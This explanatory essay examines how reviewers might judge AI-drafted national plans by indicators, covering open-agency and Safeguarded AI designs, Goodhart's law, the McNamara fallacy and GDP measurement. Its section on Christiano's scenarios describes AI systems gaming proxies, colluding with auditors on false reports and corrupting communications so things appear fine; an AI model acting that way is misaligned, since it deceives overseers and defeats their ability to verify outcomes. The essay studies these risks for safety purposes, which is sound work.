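# Judging AI Plans by Measurable Indicators When Their Outcomes Cannot Be Understood

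## How could judging AI plans come down to a few numbers?

Governments, companies and aid agencies often judge a plan by forecasting its effect on a few familiar numbers. A transport ministry weighs a railway's benefits against its cost, and a health service estimates how many years of life a new drug will add. The people who use these forecasts also know what trains and medicines are like, so they don't have to rely on the numbers alone. But AI systems may one day draft plans for whole economies and health systems, and the results may resemble nothing anyone has seen. The people who decide on such plans might then have little to go on except the numbers. Work on this problem is part of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, and it also draws on long-running arguments in economics, psychology and philosophy about what statistics can show.

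The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the reviewer is the person or body that approves or rejects it. An indicator is a number that a fixed procedure produces and that people read as a sign of how well things are going, such as the number of robberies that victims report to the police in a year. People care about being safe, which is harder to count, so the number of reports serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Validity is the degree to which an indicator tracks what people take it to show. Reported robberies have high validity as a sign of safety only where victims trust the police enough to call them.

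An indicator becomes a target when improving it earns someone a reward or approval, as when a police chief's promotion depends on fewer reported robberies. Reviewers who approve plans based on an indicator's forecast value make that indicator a target for the planner. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Designs that separate planning, evaluation and action

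Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposes an "open agency" in which different systems do different parts of the work. Much discussion of AI risk has instead imagined a single agent that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In an open agency, people give a goal to several generative models (systems that, like today's chatbots, can produce many different outputs on request), which return competing plans. Other AI systems critique and compare the plans to help people choose one. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

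Drexler thinks this suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug but is unnecessary for driving a car. He points out that a single very capable model could fill every role. The safety is meant to come from keeping the roles separate, so the parts need not be weak.

The main advantage for the reviewer is that the plan exists outside the planner. Other systems have to act on it, so the planner must write it down in a form they can use. Drexler expects that people will also be able to read it, "with caveats", and he would treat a poor explanation as a good reason to reject a plan.

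David Dalrymple, who also publishes as davidad, developed a more formal design. He took its name and many of its high-level ideas from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread. The design, which davidad set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, works roughly as follows:

- AI "modellers" and human experts build a mathematical model of the world, and people check it piece by piece.
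- AI "elicitors" help people to state what they want in the language of that model. Some elicitors also search for futures that meet every stated wish and that people would nonetheless strongly disapprove of.
- A training process searches for strategies that do well in the model, while a simulator looks for ways in which each strategy could go wrong.
- A "bargaining solver" calculates how much each strategy would benefit each group of stakeholders. It picks one that nobody could improve for one group without making another worse off.
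- Stakeholders receive reports on the chosen strategy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide together, perhaps by a weighted majority vote, whether to go ahead.

People therefore state and check the criteria beforehand, and accept or refuse the result at the end. Dalrymple has more confidence in the criteria. He calls people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and thinks that asking people to evaluate plans is worse still. He prefers formal conditions that limit the worst harms and secure a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. They add that Dalrymple expected such limits to keep people safe for a few weeks, until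 someone found a better solution, and that relying on them for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple later called the draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. Under this version a "gatekeeper" allows an AI system to operate only with a checkable proof that it stays within agreed limits. One sample limit reads, in simplified form:

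P(the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

Computers can check such a proof, but people still have to audit the model of the world and the definition of "harm". In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann makes the same point about the programme she now directs, arguing that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to understand these especially carefully. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, which is a much narrower problem than a plan for a country.

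### Why an honest plan may still defeat the reviewer

Even if the planner deceives no one, the critics are competent and the explanation is clear, the plan may be too long or too technical for one person to follow. Dividing the work helps, because specialists and AI critics can each check a part.

Understanding each step of a plan helps a reviewer much less when the outcome is unfamiliar. A town considering a reservoir can send people to a valley that has one to ask the residents whether they regret it. A reviewer can't do this for a plan that would triple the human lifespan, or hand most work to machines and leave people to arrange their lives around something else. She might follow every step, accept all the engineering, and still not know whether she would want to live in the result, because her sense of what makes a good job, marriage or old age comes from lives of the present length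 and kind.

The obvious remedy is to proceed in small steps, and both designs do. Drexler's agents act in increments, and Dalrymple puts a time limit on each strategy, so people could live through a stage, judge it, and decide whether to continue. This protects them when problems appear early and can be undone, but it does less when the first stages are pleasant and the problems come late. Dalrymple's draft considers a limit of "some number of decades" for the top-level strategy, and by then many changes may be irreversible.

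Reviewers could also refuse every plan whose outcome they cannot picture. This is safer in one respect, but it gives up whatever good those plans would have done. It also becomes harder to sustain if rival countries or companies accept similar plans.

The remaining option is to translate the outcome into terms that reviewers already know. Dalrymple's outline describes the final review in one sentence and does not specify what its reports should contain, except that they must cover both the proposed strategy and the path without it. If these two futures are very different, few descriptions will fit both. Income per person and years of life do, at least on the surface, and a committee can compare them and vote. The reports are therefore likely to consist mostly of numbers, even if nobody decides that only numbers matter.

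### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers an alternative to the usual story in which a malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence, but the first, "You get what you measure", describes a slower failure that doesn't require that motive.

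Christiano's starting example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and use more of those. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether Bob has decided well. They have to understand why an approach should lead to a good result. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way.

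| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them to work out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving their reported life satisfaction | Helping them to live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

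People already find the easily measured goals on the left easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning, in which computer systems improve by training on data, will widen the difference, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that do well on anything people can score. Early on, an improvement on the left usually brings some improvement on the right, but with enough searching it stops doing so. In his scenario, companies still report profits, but they increasingly earn them by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano does not mention GDP, the usual measure of a country's output. His nearest equivalents are wealth on paper and the appearance of prosperity, which he counts among the easily measured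 goals. Official statistics in his scenario would probably still show rising GDP, falling crime and higher life satisfaction.

For a while, people in the scenario notice the problems, improve the proxies and forbid particular abuses. Then fixing the problems becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand the work to systems that also learn by trial and error and also aim at something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really do get richer for a while and well-informed observers disagree. States that slow down fall behind the others.

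Christiano presents no data for this, and he did not think it was the most likely future. He wrote in the comments that in his median outcome, people solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. Also in the comments, Carl Shulman doubted that such a half-controlled world would be stable. The mechanism is easier to accept than the ending because, as Christiano notes, existing institutions already tilt towards goals that are easy to measure.

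*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) comes closer to the reviewer's position. In this story, AI systems design factories, and people at first train them to produce designs that look good to a human. Eventually people no longer understand what the factory robots are doing or why one design is better than another. Investment advice comes to depend on strange predictions about things like the price of electricity. So people "just evaluate these things by results", such as whether the company pays its shareholders, customers like the products and the account balance goes up. They judge international treaties the same way, because they can't tell what the treaties really do but can see that no one is dying.

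Some of these results turn out to be false. One factory colludes with its auditors and produces an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there appears fine. People respond by penalizing results that later prove false and by adding satellites, extra cameras and audits of the auditors. These measures work for a long time, but eventually machines have built most of the sensors too, and nobody can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Christiano calls the story informal. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and he places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

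### Three gaps between the number and the good

Christiano's two stories contain several kinds of failure, and what a reviewer can do depends on the kind. The failures involve four quantities. *F* is the planner's forecast for an indicator, *I* is the indicator's actual value, *R* is its value in the official record, and *V* is how well things really go for people. The reviewer wants to know *V*, but she sees *F* when she approves the plan and *R* some years later.

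Suppose a plan is forecast to cut the number of robberies that victims report from 5,000 a year to 500. If victims go on to report 2,000 and the police log all of them, the forecast was wrong, and there is a gap between *F* and *I*. If victims report 2,000 but the police log only 500, the record is wrong, and there is a gap between *R* and *I*. If victims report 500 only because people are afraid to leave their homes after dark, and the police log every one, the forecast and the record are both correct, but the indicator no longer tracks what people wanted from it. This gap, between *I* and *V*, is a failure of validity.

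The forecasting and recording gaps can hide each other. If a planner forecasts 500 robberies, victims report 2,000 and the police log 500, a reviewer who checks the forecast against the police log will find it exactly right. A long record of accurate forecasts is good evidence only if someone independent of the planner keeps the records used to check them. In an earlier text, which Shulman quoted back to him in the 2019 comments, Christiano had written that a "world which looks appealing on screen" is not the same as a good world, and that it will often be easier to control what reaches the sensors than to change the world.

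Each gap has different remedies. Checking past accuracy and building better models can improve forecasting. A formal proof of the kind Dalrymple wants can also help, but only as far as its model of the world is right. Satellites, independent auditors and penalties for false reports can improve recording. None of these remedies improves validity. Even with perfect forecasts and accurate records, people could approve a plan that delivers exactly the promised numbers but leaves them with lives they would not have chosen.

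The boundary between a validity problem and a recording problem depends on how carefully people define the indicator. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime. The gap between the two is a validity problem if frightened victims keep silent, and a recording problem if officers delete the reports. A reviewer who sees only that reported crime has fallen cannot tell which of these has happened, or whether either has.

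### An invented scorecard

The scorecard below is invented. It concerns a country of ten million people whose AI planner has proposed a thirty-year plan, which a national commission must approve or reject.

| Indicator | Today | Forecast for year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person (the value of what the economy produces, adjusted for price changes) | 1 | 20 |
| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 80 | 300 |
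| Average life satisfaction (people's own rating of their lives, from 0 to 10) | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Benefits of the plan divided by its costs, both in money | not applicable | 40 |
| Dashboard of other health, social and environmental indicators | mixed | every light green |

A twentyfold rise over thirty years means growth of about 10.5% a year. Even if the planner is honest, the critics have looked for errors and found none, and the explanation is as long as the commission wants, the members can understand a fair amount of it but cannot picture the country in year 30.

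The card does not cover how people spend their days, who makes the laws, whether families still exist in a form the commission's members would recognise, or whether anyone could reverse the plan in year 31. These are unmeasured features, aspects of the world that matter to people but do not enter the indicators. The commission can ask the planner about them, but the answers will be as hard to picture as the rest of the plan. If it rejects the plan and the forecasts are sound, it may deprive ten million people of more than two centuries of life each. If it approves the plan, it is assuming that income, lifespan and satisfaction figures mean roughly the same in that country as in this one.

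## Why do people reach for numbers when they cannot judge the thing itself?

If the commission approved the thirty-year plan because of its scorecard, it would be relying on numbers, as people have often done when a situation was too strange or complicated to judge directly. The best-known case is the American war in Vietnam. Critics call the mistake the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968.

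### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, named the fallacy in *The New Odds* (1971), a speech to a marketing conference in New York. He praised the strengths of McNamara's methods and objected only to what happens when people apply them too literally. They then go through four steps:

1. They measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine "as far as it goes".
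2. They disregard what they can't easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this artificial and misleading.
3. They presume that what they can't easily measure isn't very important. He called this blindness.
4. They say that it doesn't exist. He called this suicide.

The last two steps are beliefs, but the second is a shortcut that people can take without believing anything false. A ministry may leave a valley's beauty out of its calculations for a dam while knowing that the valley is beautiful. But if nobody considers that beauty before the decision, the ministry will decide as if it were worth nothing.

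### Counting in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the United States was trying to keep the South Vietnamese government in power against guerrillas who lived among the population, so there was no front line to follow on a map. Part of the American strategy was to kill enemy fighters faster than the other side could replace them. Units therefore reported the number of enemy dead after each fight, known as the body count. This made sense for that strategy if commanders also knew how many fighters the enemy had and could recruit.

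In Vietnam, neither the body count nor the estimate of enemy strength was reliable. Soldiers often couldn't tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer, and officers whose careers depended on high counts had little reason to be careful. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who surveyed other generals for *The War Managers* (1977), found that most thought units had often inflated the count. In 1967 the military command put enemy strength at about 300,000, while Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued for a figure closer to 600,000. Much of the difference came from part-time village militia, whom the command wanted to leave out. If units still included dead militiamen in the body count, the enemy would seem to be running out of fighters faster than it really was.

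From 1967 the Americans also ran the Hamlet Evaluation System, a regular survey of security and development in South Vietnam's rural settlements. The American advisers who filled in the forms in each district were partly grading their own work, and their superiors wanted to see progress. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, so they could report whether a hamlet had a school or an armed guard more reliably than whether its people would warn the guerrillas about a patrol. According to the ratings at the end of 1967, about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure places. A few weeks later, the Tet Offensive brought fighting to most of the provincial capitals.

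The American command in Vietnam did not rely on the body count alone, although popular accounts often say it did. According to History News Network's *Judging What's Vital*, it also collected figures on the training of South Vietnamese troops, economic projects and, later in the war, the attitudes of villagers. The hamlet system alone produced an average of 90,000 pages of reports a month. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, this was one of dozens of such systems, and nobody could make sense of all the data without a clearer strategy. More indicators did not help the command, which had no settled idea of what they should show.

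One story from the Vietnam War matches Yankelovich's fourth step. In *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008), Rufus Phillips tells how General Edward Lansdale advised McNamara in 1962 to add an "x-factor" to his list of measures. McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it, saying sarcastically that he couldn't measure it. Most officers, though, seem to have stopped at the second step. History News Network reports that they generally knew that will, morale and political strength mattered. They still reported numbers because their superiors kept asking for progress and because numbers were more tangible to people who knew little of the country's language or culture.

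The hamlet ratings also affected the war they were meant to measure. In a later version of the system, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions into one security rating from 1 to 5 and rounded it to a whole number. Air Force planners used the rating as one factor in deciding where to bomb. *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016) compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups were nearly alike before the computer rounded their ratings, but planners were significantly more likely to bomb the hamlets just below the threshold.

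Bombing made security worse. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against a sample average of 38%. It also cut the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Worse security then lowered the hamlet's next rating, which made further bombing more likely. Dell and Querubin found no such effects in a 1969 pilot, when the Americans computed the ratings but did not distribute them, which supports their reading that the ratings led to the bombing.

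The ratings may have been fairly accurate. The mistake was to assume that bombing an insecure hamlet would make it safer, and a low rating was not enough to show that this was wrong. Testing the assumption required comparing similar hamlets with and without bombing. Dell and Querubin could do so decades later largely because the wartime authorities had kept extensive records, but to explain the result they turned to interviews with prisoners and defectors, many of whom had joined the guerrillas after attacks killed members of their families.

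### McNamara's defence

McNamara had good reasons to trust numbers. The economist John Kay describes him as one of the "Whiz Kids", a group of confident, highly numerate men who brought order to American military logistics and then went to work for Ford in 1946. Mushen and Schroden (2014), in *Are We Winning?*, a history of how the US military assesses its operations, credit his methods with helping the failing company recover.

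In a 1967 speech at Millsaps College, McNamara conceded that graphs and percentages can't capture every human situation. But he insisted that "all reality can be reasoned about", and that people who refuse to quantify what they can are using less than their full powers of reason. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he explained that he had looked for other variables to indicate success or failure in Vietnam because there was no front line to follow. Under a strategy of attrition, losses were an obvious thing to count.

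Without figures, a civilian in Washington had little but the generals' word that the Vietnam War was going well. McNamara's analysts used figures to challenge the generals. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked for him, describe in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) a study of combat reports showing that the enemy started most of the fights. The enemy could therefore largely control its own losses, so a strategy of attrition was unlikely to work. Enthoven and Smith concluded that the war had suffered from too little analysis, not too much. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (2014), Bithorn similarly thought that commanders in Afghanistan paid too much attention to enemy activity and should adopt something like the Hamlet Evaluation System.

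McNamara's argument is a good reason to count whatever can be counted, but a decision-maker can't use it to work out how much weight to give everything else, and that was the problem in Vietnam.

### Answering an easier question

*Representativeness Revisited* (Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, 2002) proposed a general account, called attribute substitution, of what people do when a question is too hard for them. When the thing they have to judge (the target attribute) does not come readily to mind but a related thing (the heuristic attribute) does, they judge the related thing instead, usually without noticing the switch.

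One of their examples is an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote a short description of an imaginary graduate student called Tom W. One group of people judged how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each of nine fields. Another group ranked how likely he was to be studying each field. The second group needed to consider how many students each field has, because any student is less likely to be in a small field. But the two groups' rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97, so the second group had judged probability by resemblance.

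In this example, people substituted an impression rather than a number. According to the theory of attribute substitution, people use whatever comes to mind easily, such as a vivid story or a familiar face. They will therefore use numbers only when numbers are easier to use than the alternatives.

Christopher Hsee's experiments show that people are more likely to rely on a number when they can easily tell whether it is good or bad, a property he calls evaluability. In a 1996 experiment, he asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered more for the undamaged one, $24 against $20. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number meant little without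 another to compare it with, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

The commission's scorecard has a column for today beside one for year 30, and Hsee's evidence suggests that this layout gives the numbers much of their influence. Nobody knows what it is like to live for 300 years, but anyone can see that 300 is more than 80. Family life in year 30 may matter just as much, but it has no pair of values to compare.

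### Quantification fixation

Hsee's work suggests that people give more weight to what they can compare. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants to test whether numbers have an advantage even when the other information is just as complete. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose one attribute to present as a number and presented the other in words, symbols or a bar chart.

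| Choice | Option | Share choosing it when its stronger attribute was a number | Share choosing it when its weaker attribute was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee to promote | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
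| Worker to hire, with a real bonus at stake | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity for a real $1 donation, in person | Better on finance, worse on community | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same donation, national US sample | Better on finance, worse on community | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues call this pattern quantification fixation. Vague wording alone can't explain it. In the conference experiment, participants had a key that translated "excellent" as 5 and "moderate" as 3, and they still favoured whatever appeared as a number. In the promotion experiment, the researchers also presented both attributes in numbers or both in words. The shares choosing the employee who was likelier to advance were then 27.9% and 32.7%, which did not differ significantly. Choices shifted only when one attribute had a number and the other did not.

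The participants did not seem to think that the quantified attribute mattered more. When asked which of two restaurant attributes was more important, they gave nearly the same answers whichever one the researchers had quantified. Favouring the quantified attribute could also cost people money. In the hiring experiment, where maths scores predicted a worker's performance better than angles scores, participants earned 6% less when the researchers gave the angles score as a number and the maths score as a bar.

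Chang and colleagues favour the explanation that numbers are easier to compare. They tested this by asking people to choose between two park projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. When the scores were simple, such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park if benefit was given as a number, against 75.0% if efficiency was. When the scores were awkward fractions, such as 51/68, the effect disappeared, with shares of 72.7% and 78.4%. The effect was also stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, while skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Appointing people who are comfortable with numbers, such as economists, to a commission that judges AI plans might therefore make the problem worse.

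None of these studies tested options that participants could not picture. Tom W. was an ordinary student, and Chang and colleagues used hotels, job candidates, charities and parks, with both attributes described in comparable detail. *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, a Chicago Booth article on the same research, suggests a harder case, but only as an illustration. In it, a patient with terminal cancer weighs life expectancy, which is easy to quantify, against quality of life, which is not. Among the studies themselves, Hsee's music dictionary comes a little closer, because it was a familiar object with an unfamiliar number of entries.

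Applying these findings to an incomprehensible future is an extrapolation, and the effect could be weaker or stronger there. People who can't imagine an outcome might distrust the whole proposal, including its numbers, and prefer to keep what they have. But the participants in these experiments gave the other attribute less weight than the numbers even though they had real information about it, and a reviewer who can say almost nothing about daily life in year 30 has even less to weigh against a twentyfold rise in income. A stronger effect seems more likely if she has to choose between two plans, or between a plan and a gloomy forecast, and can't decline.

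### When the measure replaces the goal

A reviewer who gives too little weight to what she cares about may lose sight of it over time. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, which means acting as though a measure were the goal it stands for. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track loyalty with a survey score, and its managers might come to think of a higher score as loyalty itself. They can do this without cheating, unlike officials who knowingly game a target.

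In experiments reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had participants take the role of managers. Paying them according to a single measure of the company's strategy made them more likely to confuse the measure with the strategy, while paying them according to several measures reduced the confusion. A follow-up paper in 2013 found that managers who had helped to choose the strategy were less prone to it. Everyone in these business settings could understand the goal if they thought about it, so the experiments did not directly test how people judge unfamiliar futures. But they suggest that reviewers who inherit a scorecard from their predecessors will be more likely to confuse it with the goal than those who argued over what should go on it.

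The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more personal version, which he calls value capture. People with subtle values enter a setting, such as a workplace, university or social network, that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their thinking. For example, someone takes up exercise to feel better and ends up caring about their step count, or a scholar who wanted to understand something starts choosing projects by how many citations they are likely to get.

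In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen compares adopting such a metric to buying clothes off the rack. Institutions design metrics to work for large numbers of people, so a person who adopts one as their own value stops fitting that value to their own life. In his latest book, *The Score* (2026), he asks why scores are enjoyable in games but deadening in institutions. Players can drop a game's goal at the end of an evening, but a school grade or a professional ranking is much harder to set aside. In an earlier paper, *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), he argued that people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough, and that numerical systems are very good at producing that feeling.

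Nguyen's evidence consists of examples and argument, so it is unclear how often value capture happens or how far it goes. The risk for the commission would come from repetition, because a member who is uneasy about what the first scorecard leaves out might no longer notice the omissions after approving twenty plans, especially if the forecasts kept coming true.

### Numbers as a defence against distrust

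In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter looked at institutions rather than individual minds. He argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them, whereas a secure elite can rely on its own judgment. Officials under attack need a procedure that appears to leave no room for favouritism, and quantification gives them what Porter called "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

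His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways and electricity companies opposed the Corps's projects, and rival federal agencies had their own ways of calculating. Over the following decades, these conflicts pushed the Corps and the other agencies towards ever more detailed rules for calculating benefits. French state engineers had made sophisticated economic calculations since the nineteenth century, but their high status and secure positions let them treat the results as an aid to their own judgment. British actuaries of the 1850s resisted Parliament's wish for a uniform test of whether insurance companies were sound, arguing that only an experienced professional could tell.

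Porter's account fits parts of what happened in Vietnam. Mushen and Schroden find that demand for assessments of military operations, especially from senior officials, rises when progress is hard to see. They also describe recent commanders who chose metrics to support the message they wanted to give politicians and the public. In such cases, people use numbers to satisfy an audience as well as to inform themselves.

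A commission that approved an AI system's plan for a whole country would face great distrust. Its members could hardly justify their approval to ten million people by saying that the plan had seemed good to them. Even if they knew every bias described above, they would have a strong reason to cite figures for income and life expectancy. Training reviewers to think more carefully would solve only part of the problem, because the pressure to use numbers would also come from the public.

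### When relying on numbers is reasonable

The public would have good reason to want numbers. If a reviewer says that a plan felt right, others can't tell whether she was tired, flattered, bribed or persuaded by a planner that is very good at persuasion. If she cites a forecast of income per person, they can ask what it includes, repeat the calculation and compare it with what happens. Statistical predictions also outperform expert judgment in many familiar tasks.

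In the 1967 argument over enemy strength, Adams could challenge the military command because it had stated a figure, and the dispute forced both sides to say whom they were counting. It would have been much harder to challenge a general's sense that the enemy was weakening. Relying on a number is most reasonable when outsiders have their own access to the data and can reject the definition as well as the arithmetic. It also helps if people can still raise what the number leaves out, which is one reason the World Bank advises governments to protect room for judgment and deliberation when they measure public administration.

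## What would GDP tell us about an economy rebuilt by AI?

The commission's scorecard begins with a forecast that real GDP per person will rise twentyfold. GDP, or gross domestic product, measures the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists have argued for ninety years about what it shows, and several of their arguments matter more if AI changes most of what an economy produces.

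### What GDP counts

Statisticians can calculate GDP by totaling the value each business adds to the materials and services it buys, what buyers spend on finished goods, or what people and firms earn from production. The three totals should match, because whatever a buyer spends becomes someone else's income.

GDP mostly covers what people buy and sell. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of cooking, which adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home. GDP also leaves out leisure, long life and free software, and it subtracts nothing for polluted air. Schools and courts have no market price, so statisticians have traditionally valued them at what they cost to run. By that method, if an AI tutor taught children equally well at a tenth of the cost, the measured output of schools would fall.

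Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official estimates of American national income, warned against reading too much into them. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette requested the estimates in 1932 because he thought federal spending could help end the Depression, and the government needed more information to direct it. Kuznets supervised the study and was responsible for the text of the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). He told Congress that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. In a passage reproduced by Policy Research in Macroeconomics, he objected that people too often assumed a 30% fall in national income meant a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with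 twice the income was twice as well off.

Kuznets wanted to record how countries distribute their income as well as its total. In 1937 he also proposed subtracting from the total whatever does people a disservice, such as spending on arms, according to *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*. The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP* recounts that he lost the argument because governments in the Second World War and the Cold War needed to know how much their economies could produce. Governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number, although a UN expert group has proposed 31 indicators to accompany it.

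### One change, three growth rates

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and only two products. Half of the workers each provide an hour of nursing, the other half each translate a page, and an hour or a page costs $1. AI then makes translators 100 times as productive. The price of a page falls to one cent, and people still spend half of their money on each product.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
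| Hours of nursing | 50 at $1 | 50 at $1 |
| Translated pages | 50 at $1 | 5,000 at $0.01 |
| Total spending | $100 | $100 |

Total spending hasn't changed, so a statistician who wants to show the growth has to value both years' output at the same prices. There are two sets of prices to choose from:

- At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $5,050, which is 50.5-fold.
- At the new prices, the old output would be worth only $50.50 and the new output is worth $100, which is a 1.98-fold rise.
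- The Fisher index is the geometric mean of these two results, √(50.5 × 1.98), which is 10.

All three calculations are correct. People in the earlier year would have needed 50.5 times their income to buy what people in the later year have. People in the later year could spend about half their income and buy everything that people in the earlier year had. The Fisher index is a compromise, but it has a clear meaning in this example. If people split their spending equally between the two products whatever the prices, they would value this change exactly as much as having ten times as much of both.

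The United States calculates real GDP with a chained Fisher index. Statisticians compare each year with the next, using the prices of both, and multiply the yearly results together. Chaining avoids the arbitrary choice of a single base year, but measured growth between two distant years still depends on how spending changes in the years between.

### When the cheap good takes a smaller share

People may not want 100 times as many translations. In a second version of the example, they want only 500 pages, which five translators can now produce, so the other 45 become nurses. Translation falls from 50% of spending to 5%, and the Fisher index rises 3.43-fold instead of tenfold.

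Now suppose AI makes translators another 100 times as productive, and people want 1,000 pages. Translating them takes a tenth of one worker's time, so almost everyone works as a nurse.

| | Hours of nursing | Pages | Translation's share of spending | Growth by the Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% | |
| After the first hundredfold improvement | 95 | 500 | 5% | 3.43-fold |
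| After the second | 99.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.08-fold |

The second improvement was technically as large as the first, but it adds only about 8% to real GDP. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who studied the finances of the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or few people would become musicians, so concerts grow more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As manufactured goods get cheaper, activities that are hard to speed up take a growing share of people's spending.

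GDP might therefore grow slowly even if what AI can do changes enormously. Trammell thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will hold GDP back permanently before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and "the human touch". Real GDP growth, however, is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending, so the commission's forecast of 10.5% a year for thirty years implies that whatever people spend most of their money on keeps growing fast. The commission could ask the planner which goods those are.

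### Goods that did not exist before

Nursing and translation exist both before and after the change, so each has two prices to compare. In a 1996 study of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus showed how badly price indices can go wrong when a new product replaces an old one. An amount of light that cost about 40 cents from candles in 1800 cost about a tenth of a cent from a fluorescent bulb in 1992. But the usual indices followed the prices of goods such as candles, gas and electricity, and missed most of the improvement each time a better lamp arrived. Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand. People spend little on light, but if other new products resemble it, real incomes have risen much more than the official figures show.

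*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) concludes that GDP could look smooth even through a sudden jump in AI. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, explains that goods whose prices collapse, such as transistors, count for almost nothing when real GDP is calculated at recent prices. Real GDP then mostly follows the goods that technology has changed least. American real GDP has risen about sixfold since 1960, yet he thinks the equivalent of his smartphone, laptop or internet connection would each have cost at least 100 times an average person's yearly income then, if anyone could have made it at all.

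Critics replied that chaining partly solves this problem, because it counts computers at the prices of the years in which they were spreading. Wentworth had tried the chained method and thought the long-run lesson was much the same. The critics also doubted that a collapse in price shows a large benefit. For example, wine from the 2058 vintage cannot be bought today at any price and will be cheap in 2058, but that change won't transform anyone's life. Wentworth accepted in an update that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better as a measure of benefit. He defended it only as a guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

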